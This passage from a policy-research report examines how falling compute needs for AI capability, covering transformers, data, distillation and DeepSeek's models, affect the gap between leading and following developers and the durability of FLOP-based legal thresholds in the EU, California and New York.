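The first figure describes the average developer. The other two describe the developer that used the least compute, so they tend to become more extreme as more developers are included. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute. The best-scoring model at the end of the period used almost 5,000 times as much compute as the best at the start. A high catch-up rate is therefore not evidence that methods are improving the frontier equally fast.

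### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Two papers led by Hans Gundlach at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) are relevant to these rates. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, his team tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They ran ablations, swapping one component of a model for an older version and measuring how much extra compute the model then needed. They tested the main refinements of the period, including ways of encoding word order, stabilising the numbers inside the network and adjusting its weights.

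Most of the changes reduced compute by less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold improvement over the design that was standard before the transformer, but a model with all of the changes gained only 7.9-fold, evidently because some of them solve the same problem. The team then multiplied this by estimates from other research for three things it had not tested: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, 3-fold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The total was about 76-fold, which is less than 1% of 22,000.

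The ablations used very small models. To find out whether gains change with scale, the team trained transformers and the older design, called a long short-term memory network or LSTM, at a range of sizes. They fitted these curves, where C is training compute in FLOP:

transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the error that no model could remove, because text is not perfectly predictable. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage is larger in larger runs. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute a transformer saves.

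| Compute used by the LSTM | Compute a transformer needs for the same loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP | 7-fold |
| 10^18 FLOP | 3.9 × 10^16 FLOP | 26-fold |
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP | 94-fold |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP | 340-fold |

A gain is scale-dependent if it changes with the size of the run. The factor by which transformers reduce compute relative to LSTMs nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so on these curves the transformer's advantage grew by almost half each year without any new invention.

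The team identified one other gain that depends on scale. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published advice on how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more training data. Two years later DeepMind found that developers should use more of it on data. This correction, known as Chinchilla scaling after DeepMind's model, made little difference to small runs but reduced the compute needed about 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023.

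At that scale, an estimated 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain, Chinchilla scaling for 3.7-fold and everything else for 2.6-fold. The total is about 3,360-fold, revised down from 6,930-fold in the version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. In both versions, the two scale-dependent changes, transformers and Chinchilla scaling, make up nearly 90% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

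The revised total of 3,360-fold is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000-fold, a small gap given the uncertainty. Over eleven years, the two totals work out to 2.1-fold and 2.5-fold a year. But the close match is partly luck, because the team trained its LSTMs with at most about 10^17 FLOP and extrapolated the curves five orders of magnitude beyond that. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. Nobody has repeated the experiment near the frontier, where training an LSTM would be very expensive and serve no other purpose.

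The rate also depends on which older algorithm researchers compare against. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers improves in efficiency by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs. If the mixture-of-experts gain over ordinary transformers is taken as a constant 2-fold, the same models do not improve at all compared with ordinary transformers. Both rates are correct, but only the second applies to a developer who already uses transformers.

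Past progress would have been slower if training runs had stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which used the earlier version of the MIT figures, estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halved about every 7 months as training compute grew. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the estimated halving time is about 13 months, and most of that progress comes from the single switch to transformers. Past rates may be a poor guide to progress with fixed compute, however. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers in that situation might look for algorithms that suit small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

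### Better data, distillation and post-training

Gundlach's team measured how well models predict a fixed collection of text, which is a poor way to detect gains from better training data. A model trained on textbooks may answer questions much better than one trained on random web pages, without being better at predicting such pages.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of better data and better recipes for building models. For each stage of progress from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, six years of better data cut the compute needed 12-fold, while six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold.

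The combined gains were 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the period. That is a low figure, and Patel and Han give reasons to expect a higher one for frontier models. Their runs were too small to benefit from scale-dependent methods, and they used no synthetic data, expert-written data or post-training. Many improvements to model design also help mainly by preventing very large training runs from failing, which a small experiment cannot show. But filtering data may help large models less than small ones. Most of the datasets they tested are also subsets of the same archive of web pages, and developers can refine a fixed archive only so far.

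In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that exponential rates misrepresent how the field advances. Byrnes studies the safety of future brain-like AI and notes that he has never trained a language model. He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to less than 10-fold, or about 30% a year. In his view, the well-known 8-month halving time mostly reflects developers getting more out of one old invention as their training runs grew.

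Byrnes is equally sceptical of Dario Amodei's 2025 guess that better methods cut the compute needed about 4-fold a year, because he suspects double counting. For example, a company might use 60% of its chips' peak speed, drop to 40% after buying more chips because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, and get back to 60% through clever programming. The company might record a 1.5-fold efficiency gain, but an outsider who already counts the additional chips would see no improvement.

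Training cost can fall much faster than the FLOP count, as Byrnes's example of nanochat, a small open model, shows. Nanochat matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks, but it cost $73 to train, about 600 times less than GPT-2's roughly $43,000. Byrnes roughly splits this into a 6-fold saving from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from software that uses the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. Only the last two reduce the number of operations. On his split, the cost fell 2.5-fold a year over seven years, but the FLOP count fell only 1.7-fold a year.

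Writing for Epoch AI in February 2026, Ho gave a much higher best guess of about 10-fold a year, counting post-training, with an 80% interval from 2- to 50-fold. But he shared some of these doubts. At 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, and the two models' designs are not different enough to explain that. He thinks better data and scale-dependent gains explain most of it, though he is not convinced that the numbers add up.

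Distillation, in which a large model teaches a small one, raises the measured rate because researchers usually count only the small model's training compute. This makes the estimates misleading as a measure of better algorithms. But the European Commission's count also leaves out the large model's training compute, so the high catch-up rates describe rather well what a regulator would see, except where a developer generated private synthetic data.

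Post-training is the largest gap in the evidence. Ho and a colleague estimated that the early reasoning models were worth about a 10-fold increase in pre-training compute on some science and mathematics benchmarks. That gain was one-off, and it made each answer more expensive. Companies publish so little about post-training compute that nobody has worked out a reliable yearly trend.

### What the price of using models adds

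Prices provide a partial check, because companies publish what they charge even when they keep their training methods secret. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run models on several benchmarks between April 2024 and late 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at models whose weights anyone can download, and they divided the result by the fall in hardware prices. They attribute the remaining decline, about 3-fold a year, to better algorithms.

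Prices fell faster at higher levels of performance. On a test of graduate-level science, the price of scoring in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, while the price of scoring in the lowest range fell 1.7-fold. The total cost of running the tests stayed level or rose, because developers kept releasing larger models that write longer answers.

These estimates cover running a model, but they are also relevant to training, because a smaller model needs less compute per token in both. If developers cut the cost of an answer 3-fold by making models a third of the size, training compute would fall 3-fold with the same amount of training data, or 9-fold if they also cut the data to a third. The inference evidence is therefore consistent with training compute falling roughly 3-fold to 9-fold a year, provided that most of the saving came from smaller models. Byrnes thinks it did, through distillation.

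### The range the evidence supports

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3-fold | 32 months |
| Patel and Han | Public data and model recipes in small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 18 months |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Algorithms in pre-training, at growing scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 11 months |
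| Ho and colleagues | Algorithms and data in pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 8 months |
| Ho's 2026 guess for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 4 months |
| Scher, median | Least compute for a benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 16-fold | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted average | Least compute for a benchmark score, 2023–2025 | 57-fold | 2 months |

Estimates are higher when they include more sources of improvement and focus more on the developers that use the least compute. How fast thresholds erode depends on how fast the minimum compute anyone needs to match an existing model is falling, when they can use any methods the law does not count. For late 2026, a defensible range for this decline is 3-fold to 20-fold a year, with about 10-fold as a central guess. Estimates below 3-fold leave out post-training and most distillation, and those far above 20-fold depend on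 trend lines fitted to a few uncertain data points.

The estimate for the largest developers is lower. Better pre-training methods have probably cut the compute they need for a given capability by a factor of 2 to 4 each year, with a further, unmeasured reduction from post-training. Part of these gains depended on the developers' growing compute, so the gains would shrink if their training runs stopped growing. The rate may be different for small developers.

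In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI systems doing AI research could make progress accelerate by itself, with no growth in compute or human staff. Progress accelerated this way in 49% of his simulations. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all his other inputs combined, but existing estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude.

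### Whether an estimate can isolate the effect of policy

None of these figures shows how much of the fall governments caused. Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this with total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that economists cannot trace to extra workers or machines. This remainder combines the effects of company research, university research, purchased data, distillation and estimation errors without separating them.

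The data are also too noisy to show a policy's effect from when progress sped up. Ho and colleagues tested whether progress had sped up after the start of 2017, 2018 and several other years. They found a clear difference only for 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, and they warned that their test could miss smaller changes. If a public programme raised the rate from 3-fold to 3.5-fold a year, the change would be far too small for this method to detect.

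The two changes that make up nearly 90% of the gain in the MIT accounting came from Google and its sister company DeepMind, which had commercial reasons to look for them, so efficiency policy had little to do with them. Policy may have contributed more to open datasets and published training recipes, which matter most in small training runs, but no study has traced the funding behind them.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. They assume that this progress comes from experiments and grows in proportion to the compute that developers spend on them. If they are right, public research programmes add little, because they have only a small fraction of the companies' compute. But they chose that assumption partly for simplicity, and it leaves out the possibility that a good idea from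 a small team contributes more than many experiments.

The faster compute needs are already falling, the less any one policy matters. If a publicly funded method cuts the compute a model needs by a one-off 20%, the model falls under a legal limit about eleven weeks sooner when compute needs fall threefold a year, but only about five weeks sooner when they fall tenfold. An ablation could measure how much compute the method saves, but not whether a company would soon have found it anyway.

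## Whether efficiency gains favour the largest developers or their followers

When the compute needed for a given capability falls, smaller companies can match what only the richest companies could build a year or two earlier, while the richest can build something better. Whether the smaller companies catch up depends on how much each side gains from the same discovery and how much of the leaders' work the followers can copy.

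### A model of leaders and followers

Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money its developer invests in compute. An investment of i dollars buys b operations, and those operations produce a model with performance p:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

The function f_h is the price performance of hardware, and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time, so the same investment i gives higher performance p each year. Performance here is a directly measurable quantity, such as prediction error. It rises smoothly with investment, but a practical skill such as three-digit addition may appear suddenly once performance passes some level.

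On a graph of performance against investment, better chips or algorithms move the whole curve up (the performance effect) and to the left (the access effect). These are two ways of describing the same shift, so a general improvement in training cannot produce one without the other.

As an example, suppose that a leader spends $100 million on a training run and a follower spends $1 million. Their models' scores on some test rise by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective spending:

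score = 50 + 10 × log₁₀(G × i)

Here i is the investment in millions of dollars and G is the efficiency gain since the start. At first G is 1, so the leader scores 70 and the follower 50. After a threefold gain, they score about 75 and 55. The cost of scoring 70 has fallen from $100 million to $33 million, but the follower is still 20 points behind.

The follower's delay in reaching the leader's old scores depends on how fast efficiency improves:

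delay in years = ln(ratio of the two budgets) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency)

Faster efficiency gains shorten the follower's delay but never let it overtake the leader. A follower with one-hundredth of the leader's budget reaches a score of 70 after 4.2 years if efficiency improves threefold a year, and after 2 years if it improves tenfold. If a public research programme raised the yearly gain from threefold to 3.5-fold, the follower would get there about six months sooner.

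Leaders have also raised their budgets much faster than followers. According to Pilz and colleagues, AI companies' investment in compute grew about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies. If the leader in the example doubled its spending every year while the follower's stayed the same, the gap would widen by 3 points a year.

### What can break the leader's advantage

A ceiling on useful performance helps followers catch up. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending cannot improve much on that. If scores above 72 had no value in the example, the threefold gain would take the leader from 70 to 72 and the follower from 50 to 55, and later gains would help only the follower. General-purpose models do not seem close to such a ceiling, though particular uses of them may be. Even at a ceiling, the leader may keep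 its customers because they have built their work around its products.

For safety, the absolute level of capability often matters more than the gap between the leader and the follower. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 72. With a threefold yearly gain, the leader reaches that score in about five months and the follower in about four years and seven months. The leader is still 20 points ahead when the follower reaches 72, but that protects the public only if a stronger model can defend against a weaker one. This may be possible in cybersecurity, where the leader can find and fix vulnerabilities first, but it may not be in biology, where even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse one.

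Some dangerous capabilities may not need a large budget. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, whose training took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth as much as GPT-3's. If a specialised model of that size were dangerous, oversight of the largest developers would not provide an early warning.

Copying is the most important exception today, because the basic model assumes that developers have only the capabilities of models they train themselves. A follower can download a leader's weights if the leader publishes them, steal them if it does not, or train on the answers the leader's model gives customers. If copying gave the follower in the example a further fivefold gain on top of the threefold one, the follower would score 62 to the leader's 75.

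### What DeepSeek's V3 and R1 achieved

DeepSeek's models are the best-known case of a follower closing much of the gap. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company describes a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion process any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the pre-training compute was roughly

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

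If DeepSeek-V3 had used all 671 billion of its parameters to process every token, its training compute would have been about 6 × 10^25 operations, 18 times the actual figure. That ratio overstates the saving, because a model that uses all its parameters for every token could probably match V3 with fewer of them.

DeepSeek's other main techniques hardly change the FLOP count. It did much of the arithmetic with low-precision (8-bit) numbers and compressed what the model stores about earlier tokens, which mainly makes answering requests cheaper.

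DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. This figure covers only the official training run. DeepSeek notes that it excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data, but commentators often compare it with the billions that American companies spend. Epoch AI considers it implausible that DeepSeek misreported the cost of the run.

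A fairer comparison is with single training runs. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, puts the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times as much as V3. SemiAnalysis later found that V3 scored 94.1 on a set of benchmarks, against 95.5 for GPT-4o, which had come out seven months earlier. If compute needs fall 3-fold to 10-fold a year, a developer matching a seven-month-old model should need between a quarter and a half of the original's compute. This supports Amodei's argument that V3 was roughly on trend.

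DeepSeek then turned V3 into the reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training the base model on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming tasks. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, a program checked them, and the training algorithm adjusted the weights to favour answers that scored above the group's average. During this training, the accuracy of an early version called R1-Zero on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

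R1 cost $294,000 to train on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. CTV News reported that the run used 512 H800 chips. At $2 a chip-hour, $294,000 would pay for about twelve days on those chips. The $294,000 is only about 5% of the combined cost, so the earlier estimate that post-training took about 20% of R1's compute looks too high.

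Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho, estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. OpenAI showed with o1 that the approach worked, and about four months later DeepSeek reproduced it with perhaps a tenth of the compute.

DeepSeek also used R1's answers to train smaller models, with the stated aim of giving more people access to powerful AI at a lower energy cost. This is close to what efficiency policy asks for. Epoch AI collected the results for the versions built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models:

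| Model | Active parameters | AIME (school competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

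R1 has 671 billion parameters in total, so the distilled 32-billion-parameter version needs about a twentieth of the memory. Distillation can work with around 4 billion tokens, which for the 32-billion model takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP. That is one five-thousandth of R1's training compute, not counting the compute used to train the Qwen base model. The distilled model scores slightly below R1 on easy tests, but the gap is large on hard ones.

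### How developers with less compute keep up

Ho considers three ways a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute might make up the difference. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than its rivals, since a method that helps both equally leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

A follower can try to find better methods before its rivals do. A shortage of compute, like the one export controls caused at DeepSeek, pushes it to use compute more efficiently but leaves less for experiments. A company planning an enormous run has more to lose if an untested method fails, so followers can take more risks. But the richest companies pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for prices. Most major advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with plenty of compute. Ho sees no reason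 to expect followers to innovate faster.

Replicating a leader's discovery is cheaper than making it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of o1. A follower still has to work out the missing details and complete a new training run, which may take three months, and by then the leaders have made further progress. Leaders also copy followers, particularly when followers publish their methods.

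If replication were easy, followers would need few experiments and could spend most of their research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI tested this using the financial accounts of two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu AI). Final runs took up a minority of research compute at both, as they did at OpenAI. MiniMax's share was higher than OpenAI's, as expected if followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's was not, and three companies are too few for a firm conclusion.

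Ho finds the best evidence for the third method, distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens. The saving in compute is very large on some narrow tests and probably several-fold across broad abilities. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though other improvements also contributed. Ho guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

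Leading developers can limit this kind of copying by keeping their best models private or selling access only to chosen customers. A copied model may also do well on the tests its developer had in mind but worse on other tasks.

### The gap in late 2026

Researchers track followers mostly by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed models. Epoch AI found that the leading open models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had measured in October 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about eleven times as much training compute (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi), although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

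*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent comparison. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. It grows daily until the next open release, so a figure for a single date can mislead. Raschka put the lag at release at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, so there is no clear trend.

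The gap looks wider on private tests, which developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and put open ones 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also uses private tests, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of about six months.

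Cybersecurity is the best-measured dangerous capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months. AISI regards the lag as the time defenders have to prepare, because anyone can remove the safeguards from downloaded weights, which cannot be recalled.

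These lags allow a rough check on Ho's guess. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows 3.4-fold a year and their methods improve 2-fold to 4-fold, so their effective compute grows 7-fold to 14-fold. A follower four months behind then has about half the leaders' effective compute. If it has a tenth of their actual compute, it must have made up a factor of about 5 through copying, better use of its chips or its own ideas. That is consistent with the several-fold saving that Ho attributes to distillation.

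However, open models are an imperfect stand-in for poorly funded developers. Amazon is one of the world's largest buyers of computing equipment, yet its open model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. How far open models lag depends on which companies choose to publish their models as well as on who can afford to train them.

### Efficiency gains that grow with compute

The two-developer example assumed that a discovery saves both developers the same proportion of compute, but the savings from the transformer, the most important discovery of the period, depended on how much compute a developer had. On the MIT team's fitted curves, a developer with 100 times as much compute gets about six times as large a gain from switching to transformers. If the follower in the example gained threefold, the leader would gain about 18-fold. The follower would rise from 50 to 55 and the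 leader from 70 to 83, widening the gap from 20 points to 28.

The mixture-of-experts design that made V3 cheap to train may belong in the same group. The MIT accounting treated its gain as a constant factor of 2, but Forethought cites two later studies, one estimating a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20. The estimates differ, but both studies find that the gain keeps growing in larger runs. DeepSeek also reported that its way of overlapping computation with communication would let it train larger models without extra overhead.

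Reinforcement learning, the method behind R1, may also favour large developers. It can only reward correct answers that the model produces, and a weak model may almost never produce any. Forethought reports that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones, but nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Filtering training data seems to favour smaller developers. One study that Forethought cites found that filtering helps small training runs, but that developers with enough compute do best without it.

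Forethought concludes that a limit on the size of training runs would hold back capability for longer than the usual estimate implies. That estimate has the compute needed for a given capability falling threefold each year, but part of the fall came from training runs getting larger. This weakens the case that Scher and colleagues make for restricting algorithm research in addition to training runs. Forethought also concludes that if training runs keep growing, attempts to slow algorithmic progress will do little, because large runs make the best methods easier to notice. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would beat the older design by a factor of 100 at today's scale, and somebody would soon find it.

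By the same reasoning, a public programme that found such a method would mostly bring forward a discovery the leaders were likely to make.

### Harms from small models

Followers can cause harm without coming near the frontier. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Puri (2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on cheap hardware. Puri collected benchmark scores for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model on the list scored 52% at the time.

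Puri then broke historical cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and fake sexual images into tasks such as writing posts or generating audio, and measured how much computation small models would need to repeat them. Ten Nvidia V100s, an old chip, would be more than enough for any of the campaigns, and ten sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total. He also cites an experiment in which a language model with 7 billion parameters was more persuasive on political questions than a human control group.

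The calculation assumes that small models are good enough for the job, which Puri acknowledges nobody has fully established. High benchmark scores can reflect training aimed at the benchmark. The rise in fraud he reports is weak evidence about small models, since investigators seldom know which model a criminal used. Still, small models have kept improving since he collected his data, and none of these campaigns requires an especially capable model.

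This is consistent with the finding that leaders stay ahead. Faking a voice or writing a convincing scam was once near the limit of what AI could do, but the access effect has since let almost anyone do it. Rules aimed at the largest training runs were never likely to prevent this. Puri also measured ordinary uses of AI, such as transcribing customer calls and predicting protein structures, and found that each took more computation than any of the campaigns. A compute limit low enough to block the campaigns would therefore block these ordinary uses too.

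More dangerous skills are also spreading, but through large open models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

### Which efficiency work spreads capability and which advances the frontier

Governments that fund efficient AI support several kinds of work, which affect leading developers and their followers differently. This is a judgement based on the evidence above, because nobody has measured the effects side by side.

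| Efficiency work | What followers gain | What it adds at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing finished models | Models run on cheap hardware | Little, beyond cheaper answers and synthetic data |
| Distillation | Much of a stronger model's ability at a small fraction of its training cost | Little, because the stronger model has to exist first |
| Filtering training data | A clear saving in small runs | Possibly nothing in the largest runs |
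| New architectures, such as mixture of experts | A moderate saving | A saving that is probably larger, and grows with the run |
| Getting more work out of each chip | Cheaper runs | Cheaper runs, in about the same proportion |
| Publishing methods | Results they could not afford to find themselves | Some gain, since leaders read the same papers |
| Publishing weights | The full capability at once | Little |

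The kinds of efficiency work that do least to advance the frontier tend to do most to spread existing capabilities. Compression and distillation suit an environmental programme well because they cut the energy used for every answer, and they seem to add little to a race among the leading developers. But they carry the greatest risk of misuse. Research on new architectures does more to advance the frontier and less to spread existing capabilities, though followers benefit from it as well.

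A programme could reduce the conflict by funding small models for particular jobs instead of small general-purpose ones. Ho notes that distillation saves the most compute when the developer cares about only a narrow skill. A company that sorts invoices or detects spam doesn't need a model that can also write software. But the narrow skill has to be harmless, because the same technique could be used to train a hacking model with little compute.

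## What falling compute needs do to legal thresholds

The methods that help followers keep up also let them build strong models with fewer operations, so a regulator who looks for large FLOP counts can miss those models. The legal thresholds stay the same while the compute needed for a given capability falls and the largest training runs grow. How much this weakens a law depends on which duties its threshold triggers, which other criteria the law uses, and how quickly officials can change the threshold.

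### The thresholds in force

The EU has the lowest threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, and then takes on the Act's extra duties for such models. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, considering its number of parameters, training data, benchmark results and reach. It presumes that reach is high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

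The Commission can change the figure without new legislation by adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and the member states' governments then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, and the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the National Law Review, every developer of a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the office assessments of the risks from using their models internally. No Californian agency can designate a model below the threshold as covered.

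An earlier version of SB 53 let California's Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation so that the law could keep up with the technology, according to a California Assembly analysis. To address opponents' concerns, legislators later removed that power, raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, and excluded models below the compute threshold, according to a September 2025 Assembly analysis.

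Those changes went against expert advice that the state had commissioned. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended combining training compute with other measures and including a way to update thresholds. Under SB 53 as passed, a state agency only recommends new definitions each year, and the legislature has to enact them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, criticizes this arrangement in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), but notes that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. Congress passes far fewer, so a threshold fixed in federal law would probably go unchanged for much longer.

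California had considered a more flexible design in 2024. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* would have let a state agency set the compute thresholds from 2027. It also had a cost test, under which a model counted only if its training compute cost more than $100 million. At the prices in the hypothetical training run used earlier, the bill's initial threshold of 10^26 FLOP costs about $107 million, so the two tests would have covered nearly the same models. But a dollar of hardware buys about 38% more computation each year. A year later the same run would cost about $78 million, and the bill would no longer have covered the model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as the largest ones.

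New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, including the 10^26-operation threshold and the $500 million revenue test. The version the legislature first passed also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addresses copying more directly than any FLOP threshold does. Illinois has enacted a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

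Congress has not enacted a compute threshold. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set a federal minimum standard and treat AI that develops its own successors as a new category of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has drafted a separate bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### How long a fixed figure lasts

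If a capability takes C operations today, the threshold is T, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, then

years until the capability fits under the threshold = ln(C ÷ T) ÷ ln(r)

The table applies this to three cases, using rates from the published estimates. The 5 × 10^26 cases start from the size of Grok 4's training run, the largest known.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | From 10^26 to 10^25 | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^26 | From 5 × 10^26 to 10^25 |
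|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 18 months | 43 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 8 months | 20 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 7 months | 17 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months | 11 months |

These times are for the most efficient developer. An average developer takes longer, and the 60-fold rate rests on trend lines with very few models. If compute needs fall 10-fold a year, which is the central guess, a capability that takes exactly California's threshold amount of compute today could take only the EU's threshold amount in a year.

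The same arithmetic applies to the existing thresholds. Newsom signed SB 53 in late September 2025, a little over fourteen months ago. If compute needs have fallen 3-fold a year since then, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP at the signing needs about 2.7 × 10^25 now. If they have fallen 10-fold a year, it needs about 7 × 10^24, which is below even the EU's threshold.

The AI Act came into force in August 2024. If compute needs fall 3-fold a year, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP then would need about 8 × 10^23 today. This does not prove that the Commission should lower its threshold by the same factor because, as Heim and Koessler argued, better defences may have made the old capability less dangerous. But a regulator who relies on this argument needs evidence that defences did improve.

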